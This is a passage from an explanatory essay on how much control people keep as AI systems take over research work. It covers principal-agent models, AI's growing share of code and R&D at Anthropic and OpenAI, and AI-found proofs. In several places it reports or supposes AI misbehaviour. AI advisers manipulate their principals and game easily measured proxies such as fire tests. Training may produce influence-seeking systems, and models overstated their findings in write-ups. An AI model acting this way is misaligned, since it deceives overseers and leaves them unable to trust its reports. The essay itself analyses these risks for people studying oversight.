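Now suppose α falls to 0.4, perhaps because the company that supplies the AI has retrained it, and the director carries on as before. Her payoff drops to 50, the same as if she had used no AI and investigated until she was certain. With the weaker AI, the same unnoticed fall would have lowered her payoff by only 2.9, instead of 28.9. If she noticed the fall, she would raise *E* to 0.62 and get 57.2.

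She might notice, because when she works out the answer herself, she now disagrees with the AI's proposal 60% of the time instead of 20%. If she made a hundred decisions a year, she could compare her answer with the AI's in about 23 of them, and would probably realise within months that something had changed. But if she makes four large decisions a year, she can do so only about once a year, and one disagreement would not tell her much.

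The model is too favorable to the director in several ways. It assumes that she learns from sources other than the AI, whereas the director in the story puts her questions to the system that wrote the proposal. It treats each decision separately, so her skill at investigating doesn't decline as she does less of it. It also assumes she knows exactly what she wants once she has the facts, so the AI can't shape her next goal.

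In other ways, the model is too pessimistic. In the original version, a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts in less effort, so the boss may do better to intervene less. Checking an AI system's work does not reduce its effort, so the director can check as often as she likes. Formal authority can also be more useful than the basic model implies. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would seriously harm the principal, she can withhold approval until the agent rules those out, provided that he can give her evidence she can verify.

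Their other results are mostly discouraging for her. A boss loses real authority to her subordinates when she has too many of them or has to decide quickly. More surprisingly, she also loses it when she can measure a subordinate's performance well enough to pay him by results, because he works harder and she has less reason to watch him. Aghion and Tirole give the example of General Electric in the 1980s. Its head office ran the long-established businesses through budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention, but was closely involved in high-technology ones such as aircraft engines, whose performance was harder to measure. Similarly, a laboratory might leave AI systems alone where it can measure their performance.

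### Goals that are easy to measure

This would be fine if the number measured the right thing. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) explains why it might increasingly fail to. Anyone can pursue a goal that is easy to measure over a short period by trying many things and keeping whatever works. For example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can test different messages on him. But helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice requires understanding what would make the vote a good one, because no quick measurement shows whether the help has succeeded.

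*What failure looks like* gives several pairs of this kind. The police can reduce reported crime or prevent crime, and an adviser can increase a client's wealth on paper or her effective control over resources. People already find the first of each pair easier to achieve. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search through far more strategies than people can, including those that raise the number without achieving what the number was meant to measure. In the essay's most relevant example, investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world. Eventually, the advisers surrounding them manipulate them into thinking they have changed it.

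This suggests that *e* and α may be connected. The director's example raised *e* from 0.3 to 0.95 and kept α fixed. But if an AI system gets better at finding batteries that pass a fire test, it will also get better at finding batteries that pass for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a coating that happens to resist the particular heater used in the laboratory. With a weak system, α may be high mainly because the system can't find many such batteries. A stronger system could lower α while the director rationally checks less.

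People can fix their measures when they notice the problem, and Paul Christiano expects them to do so for a while. He thinks the fixes will eventually become too difficult for unaided human reasoning, so people will hand the work to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. This is the weakest step in his argument, because it assumes that AI can't help people with the goals that are hard to measure.

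A current AI system can discuss what a fire test is for, and the director could ask it to flag any battery that seems to exploit the test. How reliably it did so would depend on whether its training had rewarded reporting such problems or only achieving high scores.

The economist Robin Hanson raises a broader objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, his reply to Paul Christiano. Economists have studied principals and agents in great detail and have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. The losses in their models are modest, even though the models usually assume perfectly rational agents. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be better off choosing stupid ministers.

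The director's example supports Hanson up to a point, since she gains a great deal from the stronger AI as long as α holds. But his argument is about whether the monarch is better off, and a child monarch with brilliant ministers can live very well while deciding almost nothing. The child will also grow up, whereas the director may fall further behind her systems every year. Hanson lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, including hidden information and easy coordination among agents. AI systems could well be worse than human ministers on both.

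### AI advisers and human experts

People can direct doctors and engineers partly because these experts share some of their clients' interests. An engineer may want an easier week or a bigger department, but she also drives across the bridge she designs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that an AI agent has no interests of its own. That would remove the usual reason for agents to shirk or build empires, but also any stake in whether the bridge is safe. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) agrees that agents lack interests but argues that the gap between formal authority and control persists and moves to whoever designs and configures the agent. Paul Christiano is less sure that AI systems will lack interests. In the second half of *What failure looks like*, he argues that training could accidentally produce systems that seek influence, because performing well in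 training is a good way to gain influence.

Experts can also lose their licences or their savings if they give negligent advice. An AI system has neither, so liability has to fall on its supplier or its user. Aghion and Tirole describe a traditional legal view that a boss with the power to intervene should pay when a subordinate can't. They also report growing support for taking real authority into account, so that a parent company with a few subsidiaries would be more liable than one with many. Applied to AI, this approach could perversely make a director who approved a thousand AI projects a year less liable than one who approved ten, because nobody could expect her to have understood them all.

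An AI system can write ten more proposals before the director has finished reading the first, and the less time she has for each, the more likely she is to approve it without much investigation. But she can also ask the system to argue the opposite case or redo the analysis with different assumptions, and have the answer in minutes. She can do this more often than most human experts would tolerate. These checks will expose some mistakes, but not those the system repeats every time.

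To catch those, she needs a second opinion. A patient who distrusts one surgeon can see another, who may have trained elsewhere and might want to prove the first one wrong. Two AI systems from competing companies may be less independent than two surgeons, because they may have learned from much of the same material and then gone through similar further training.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, provides some evidence on this. He gave AI models 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options, one that put a value such as safety, honesty or privacy first and one that favoured the business. In one dilemma, a food factory finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and must either keep producing while it monitors the problem or stop until it finds the source. Park asked each model about each dilemma 50 times. In every dilemma, small models from OpenAI and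 Anthropic chose the option that put safety, honesty or a similar value ahead of the business all 50 times.

Training seems to explain much of this agreement. Park also tested a small version of Meta's Llama before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and respect its maker's values. The model favoured the safety-minded option in 10 of the 20 dilemmas before this training and in 19 after it. But the commercial models differed when Park added pressure, for instance by saying that the company was close to bankruptcy. OpenAI's model changed its majority answer in 15 of 60 cases and Anthropic's in only one.

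These were small models choosing between two options, and careful human advisers might also have agreed on most of the dilemmas. But a manager who asked both models could easily have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation. She could not have retrained them, because companies that buy such models can adjust the instructions but not the values the supplier has trained in. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) makes a similar point about public agencies, which have less control over what they delegate because they depend on outside suppliers and standard tools.

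The director can still dismiss her AI adviser, as agency law expects of a principal. But if the replacement has the same blind spots, she would do better to consult a chemist who has worked on the problem without either adviser.

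## How much of AI development do AI systems already do?

If people are losing control of research anywhere, the signs should appear early at the companies that develop AI, because nearly all of their work happens on computers and they can use stronger models than the ones they sell. Some of these companies now publish figures on how they work, but the figures are better at measuring how much work AI does than at showing who decides what to work on.

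### Writing the code

By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, according to *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. The true figure for May may have been a little higher, because the company's records miss some of Claude's code and the remainder includes lines generated by other software. A securities filing in October put the share for September at over 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

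The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the filing gave a figure of over 45 times for the third quarter. Anthropic called the first figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain because it counts lines regardless of quality, and the second presumably overstates the gain even more.

Surveys have problems too. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report.

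Anthropic's staff still set the goals for engineering work, but they often leave Claude to choose the method as well as write the code. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude chose which settings to test, tried them one after another, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This would normally have taken a person two or three days. The engineer gave up little control, because she had chosen the problem and anyone could see whether the jobs had stopped crashing.

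### What it means for AI to lead

Lines of code are a poor measure of who is running a project. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI took a more direct approach. It divided AI development into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI systems automate it. The tasks fall into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments and models, analysing results, and communicating them.

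In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude did the work under human supervision, which is more than helping a researcher with her own task but less than full automation.

Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, which also depends on how the company counts work. Claude's share could be large if it led all of the debugging, even if it led none of the planning and people still chose every project. Handing over only the choice of projects would hardly change the share, but people would lose more control than they would by handing over the debugging.

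The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is still striking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of self-rated data is little to extrapolate from, especially if the easiest tasks shifted to AI first.

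### Agents at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this into 24.8 agent-hours per human workday and rightly warns that it does not amount to 3.1 times as much research. Agents run in parallel, and some of their work is wasted. A researcher who sets four agents on the same bug and keeps the first fix has used four agents' time to fix one bug.

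OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system needs a good deal of supervision. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

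This is mildly good news for control, because it suggests that researchers followed the work closely enough to correct it. The rate will probably fall as agents improve, but it would also fall if researchers stopped paying attention, and readers could not tell from the count alone which had happened.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories. Every category grew between January and August 2026, with notable growth in technical help and the monitoring of experiments. High-level planning remained a minimal share, but this figure can understate how much planning researchers delegate, because OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. The code for an experiment may take thousands of tokens, while advice to abandon the experiment fits in a sentence. A researcher who asked an agent every morning which of three experiments to run would be delegating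 a lot of planning, but the answers would add very little to planning's share of tokens.

Researchers have also begun asking agents for help they used to get from colleagues. Posts to one of OpenAI's main internal support channels have declined, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. An Anthropic employee described each favour now asked of Claude as "a lost bid for human collaboration". The agents are faster, but those conversations also helped people learn what was going wrong in each other's projects.

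OpenAI next aims to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision. But in the same account it said that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, and that it does not assume getting there quickly would be desirable. It also promised to slow or stop development where its safeguards fell short, as it briefly did with some training in the summer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned of the dangers and called for a slowdown. OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), added that "humans are still central to AI development", according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

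### Experiments with a fixed goal

AI systems do best when someone else has set the goal and decided how to measure success. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so these results don't imply that a real model could be trained 52 times faster. They are more useful for comparing models with each other and with people.

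One Anthropic experiment in AI safety research tested, roughly, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured success as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97%. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another.

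The comparison wasn't quite even. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times what two people work in a week, although their computing cost $18,000, or only $22.50 an hour. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents may have partly found methods that suited the test, though good methods often fail at larger scale for other reasons. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, which mattered a great deal because the agents could try hundreds of approaches and keep whichever scored best.

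AI systems did much worse in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it.

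Both experiments had a score to aim for, so the difference in results may instead come from the human work used for comparison. Anthropic compared its agents with two people who had a week, whereas Epoch AI compared its models with a method it had selected because it worked. Most human attempts to invent such a method would probably also have achieved only a small fraction of its gain. The agents therefore seem able to beat ordinary research effort on a well-defined problem, but not yet to match a field's best-known successes.

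Success is harder to define for open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and researchers may judge rival work on their own question harshly. But unlike the scores above, this experiment relied on judges who knew the questions well.

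### Research taste

Research taste is judgment about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic thinks people still have better research taste than AI systems, but it has tried to measure whether that advantage is shrinking.

Its researchers collected real sessions from January to March 2026 in which staff used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. They found 129 moments when the person took a detour before getting back on track. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's next step or the person's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the person 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 64% of the time.

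The researchers had chosen moments when the person went wrong, so 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's staff. When they ran the same test on 127 other moments, when the person's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

To combine the two results in a rough calculation, suppose every decision were either a detour or a strong step, and a fraction *p* were detours. Mythos Preview would then beat the person in 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) of decisions. That is more than half, which would mean better judgment overall, only if its human colleagues took detours in more than about 68% of decisions. Most steps probably lie between the two kinds, and nobody ran the models' suggestions to see where they would have led.

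The improvement from 51% to 64% is harder to dismiss, because both models were tested on the same moments. An engineer who could recognise her own detours might benefit from asking Claude's opinion when they happen. Still, choosing the next step in a debugging session takes little judgment compared with deciding whether the project is worth a year of work.

METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of the reason is that developers improve models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is straightforward in coding and mathematics but difficult when nobody will know for months whether a research direction was good.

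Anthropic makes two arguments for why a lack of research taste may not hold AI back for long. The first is that most progress in AI is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could greatly speed up research even while people supplied all of the taste. The second is that models may get better at taste, just as they went from explaining jokes badly to explaining them well.

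The first argument is more convincing, and what it describes already affects human control. Anthropic reports an "explosion of new ideas, initiatives, tools, and simulations", far more than it can pursue. Its staff still choose which ones to pursue, but they give each choice less attention.

### Long tasks, in tests and at work

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports the latest figures, with horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

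The pace of improvement is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

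The figures from inside companies are much lower. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results also varied by type of task. According to Udinmwen, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

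Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that forecasters have badly overestimated AI. He compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length METR-based estimates would predict for the same models. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. His figures imply that agents reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

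Naam is probably right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can hand an agent 27 hours of ordinary research and expect it back finished. Test tasks come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, and real ones often have neither. But as some of his critics object, real requests can also be impossible, and failing at an impossible task doesn't show that an agent has a short horizon. This difference between test and real tasks also matters for human control, though neither side emphasises it. Real tasks are hard partly because somebody has to decide what the request meant, and researchers have to stay involved as long as agents do this badly.

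### Faster progress, with the same people

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI agents, despite their unreliability, had sped up AI development there. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

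METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

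A doubling sounds modest beside 45 times as much code, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies a very large change in how researchers work. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She uses a range of two to three times.
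2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase requires four to nine times as much effective labour.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which roughly matches the required speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment. The second step also depends heavily on an assumption about the relative importance of computing power and labour. If computing power mattered more than labour, the required speed-up would be larger and the staff's reports would no longer match it.

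She compares the effect to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. The comparison describes output well but is misleading about control, because Anthropic's researchers still have only one day to direct and understand what used to be ten days' work. One employee wrote that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

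Outsiders know even less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In August, the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version made this claim less confidently and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

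### Which stages have moved

The five stages of research have moved to AI to very different degrees.

| Stage | What AI systems do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggest ideas, few of which have proved good in tests | Choose the problems and set priorities |
| Designing a method | Often choose the method for engineering and for problems with a clear score | Set the goal and the score, and step in on many longer tasks |
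| Doing the work | Write most of the code at Anthropic, and run and monitor many experiments | Direct, correct and restart the agents |
| Judging the result | Check code and rate the success of tasks | Decide which research findings to believe |
| Deciding what to do with it | Little, as far as the companies report | Decide whether to scale up, pause or release |

In practice, people at Anthropic and OpenAI can still decide which projects to pursue at the first stage and whether to release a model at the last. They have less say over the middle stages, mostly because they have chosen to spend their time elsewhere.

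AI systems do more of the judging than the companies' descriptions suggest. OpenAI says that people "judge which ideas and results to pursue", which is probably true of the large decisions, but an AI classifier decided which of its agents' tasks had succeeded. At Anthropic, Claude judged whether coding sessions had succeeded and whether Claude or a researcher had suggested the better next step, and Anthropic's models rated how much of the company's research Claude led. Executives who want to know how much they have delegated therefore already rely partly on AI judgments. They could have people re-rate a sample, which would take little effort at present, while the staff who did the delegated work themselves a year or two ago are still there.

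## What has changed in mathematics and the natural sciences?

People still supply most of the important ideas at the AI companies, but in mathematics AI systems have begun to supply important ideas as well, as two results from the autumn of 2026 illustrate.

### Two results

The first concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has a set of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule lists three switches with a position for each, and a setting of the switches satisfies the rule if at least one of the three is in its listed position. The task is to find out whether any setting satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about a thousand possible settings, and a few hundred switches have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. In 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the number of steps needed to solve the hardest puzzles also grows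 exponentially with the number of switches, whatever the method. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that there is some number *c* above zero such that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for the hardest puzzles with *n* switches.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof by an internal AI system that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, explains the result. Leaving out a constant and some smaller factors, the new method takes 2^(*fn*) steps, where

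*f* = log log *n* / √(log *n*).

As *n* grows, *f* falls towards zero, so the method eventually beats 2^(*cn*) for every *c*. But *f* falls very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for 65,536 switches and reaches one half only at about 10^77. The result won't make planning a timetable any faster, but it matters because theorists had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and they now need different arguments.

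Anthropic soon posted its own refutation. According to the company's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

People did more of the checking. Xu Yue (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, an article for a Chinese science newspaper, that OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead the effort to understand, verify and publish its proof. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, and OpenAI paid none of them. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the group produced a clearer one before the release. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof.

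The second result concerns the minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, such as towns joined by cable. For decades, nobody knew whether a method that makes no random choices could always find one in time proportional to the size of the network. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that can. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

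| | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Minimum spanning trees |
|---|---|---|
| Who posed the problem | Impagliazzo and Paturi, in 1999 | Computer scientists, decades ago |
| Who gave it to an AI | OpenAI and Anthropic | Khanna, Putterman and Song |
| Who found the idea | Internal models at both companies | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Who checked it | A proof-checking program and outside experts | Khanna, Putterman and Song |
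| Who simplified it | Williams's group, O'Donnell and Kintali | Khanna, Putterman and Song |

In both cases people posed the question and decided what to do with the answer, but AI found the answer, which is the work that used to make mathematicians famous.

### Knowing that and knowing why

The proof-checking program was Lean. To use it, a person or an AI system writes a mathematical statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. When the core accepts the whole proof, the statement follows from the axioms, even if the accompanying paper explains the proof badly. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*), but that is usually far less work than reading the proof.

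A mathematician can confirm an AI's theorem without trusting the AI, but the director of the battery laboratory must either trust the AI's report or pay someone to repeat the work.

Checking a proof, whether in Lean or by hand, does not explain why the theorem is true. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a manuscript as a new graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began presenting it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He really understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague found another proof.

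Formalisation can even obscure the idea behind a proof. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a well-known proof that comes down to a single formula. Lean also requires a separate argument for very short inputs and a proof that a computer can carry out some simple operations quickly. Fortnow had left the second point out of his own explanation because it is so obvious, but it is very complicated to formalise.

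Whether people understand a proof or know only that Lean accepted it affects what they can do next. The new method for 3-SAT gives no faster way to solve the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Someone who has studied the area can explain that translating the cities into switches produces so many switches that the speed-up disappears, so she knows that a translation using fewer switches would be worth looking for. Someone without that understanding would have to ask the AI where to look. In the terms used earlier for control, Lean makes it easy to refuse a false result but helps people much less to redirect the research.

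### The medallists' argument

On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a protest against the way AI companies were using their subject. It came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many areas, but they object to what happens when companies treat such problems as a benchmark.

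The medallists say that mathematicians want to understand shapes, numbers and natural phenomena. They say that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of progress, because nobody could do it without new insights. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also chose problems for students mainly to develop their skills. If an AI system produces the solution directly, the world gets the answer but not necessarily the insights, the simplified explanation or the training. The medallists fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground".

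The medallists also complain that companies rush to announce results without isolating the new methods or properly crediting earlier work. They add that the ideas in an AI proof will be lost unless willing mathematicians take them up, which burdens people who did not ask for the work. They do think AI could improve mathematical understanding, but they say the outcome will largely depend on the people who control the technology. They expect other kinds of intellectual work to face the same problem.

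More than 7,000 people signed the Fields medallists' letter within a week. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but denies that understanding is every mathematician's main goal. He says some mostly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians can interpret AI proofs afterwards, as they do with difficult human ones. They already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and no individual can absorb the whole human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that understanding matters most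 but thinks the medallists should have examined academia itself. Universities have for decades rewarded people for producing papers, so Doğan finds it odd to blame machines for becoming good at it.

The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is good evidence for Nguyen's view. Experts produced simpler proofs in two days. Less than a month after the announcement, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026) outlined the argument on a blog that also covers origami. AI can also help explain proofs. Fortnow points out that readers who get stuck can now ask an AI system for help, and he thinks Claude writes up proofs better than the OpenAI model that found many of them.

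But this case was unusually favourable. The hypothesis was famous, and the two people who had proposed it were available and willing to work on its refutation without pay. On 6 October, by contrast, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems at once (Fortnow, 2026, *Open No More*). If three specialists needed a month to understand the work on each problem, understanding all of it would take 93 person-years. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own mathematical advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

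The reply also assumes that there will be people who can do the interpreting. O'Donnell could simplify the proof quickly because he had spent years on hard problems of his own. Gowers recalls an experience that supports the medallists. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers. He later understood that topic much better than if a teacher had shown it to him. Reading a finished proof may not train people in the same way. About 70% of the early-career mathematicians surveyed by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff in autumn 2026 already thought their chances of staying in the field had recently fallen.

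Universities could partly answer Doğan by changing what they reward. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes academic credit for "motivated explanations", comparable to the credit mathematicians used to get for solving open problems. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a statement by theoretical computer scientists who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards and to examine how well the candidate understands them.

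### Where experiments set the pace

Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean, so a person or a machine has to run the experiment. In September 2026 the company Insilico Medicine gave the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. In Insilico's announcement, the lead investigator said approval would take another three to four years if things went well. People stay involved during that time because doctors, ethics committees and regulators can all stop the trial.

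AI has made analysis of existing data much faster. OpenAI reported that thousands of agents analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026). The agents linked the effects of disrupting particular genes to the published literature and suggested possible mechanisms. Scientists still choose which mechanisms to test, but only from the agents' suggestions.

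It can be hard to tell whether people or AI directed a scientific search. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reported that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

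If Mestre is right about the guidance, people had more control over this discovery than the announcement implied. The agents may also have reached the same result independently, since both groups could search much of the same public data. The instructions and logs would help settle the matter, but Anthropic holds them. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did, and finding out requires laboratory work.

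Some automated laboratories now run many experiments designed by AI. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a language model to an automated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. The model designed six rounds of experiments, covering more than 36,000 mixtures, and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. People chose a goal that was easy to measure, handled the reagents and improved the protocols.

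Results are harder to judge when the goal is to discover something new. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) reported that the robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Software interpreted the X-ray measurements used to identify each product. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. About two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the predictions assumed. The correction came from chemists who could interpret X-ray patterns themselves and took the trouble to do so. The A-Lab is old by AI standards, though, and better software might not repeat its mistakes.

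### What scientists choose to study

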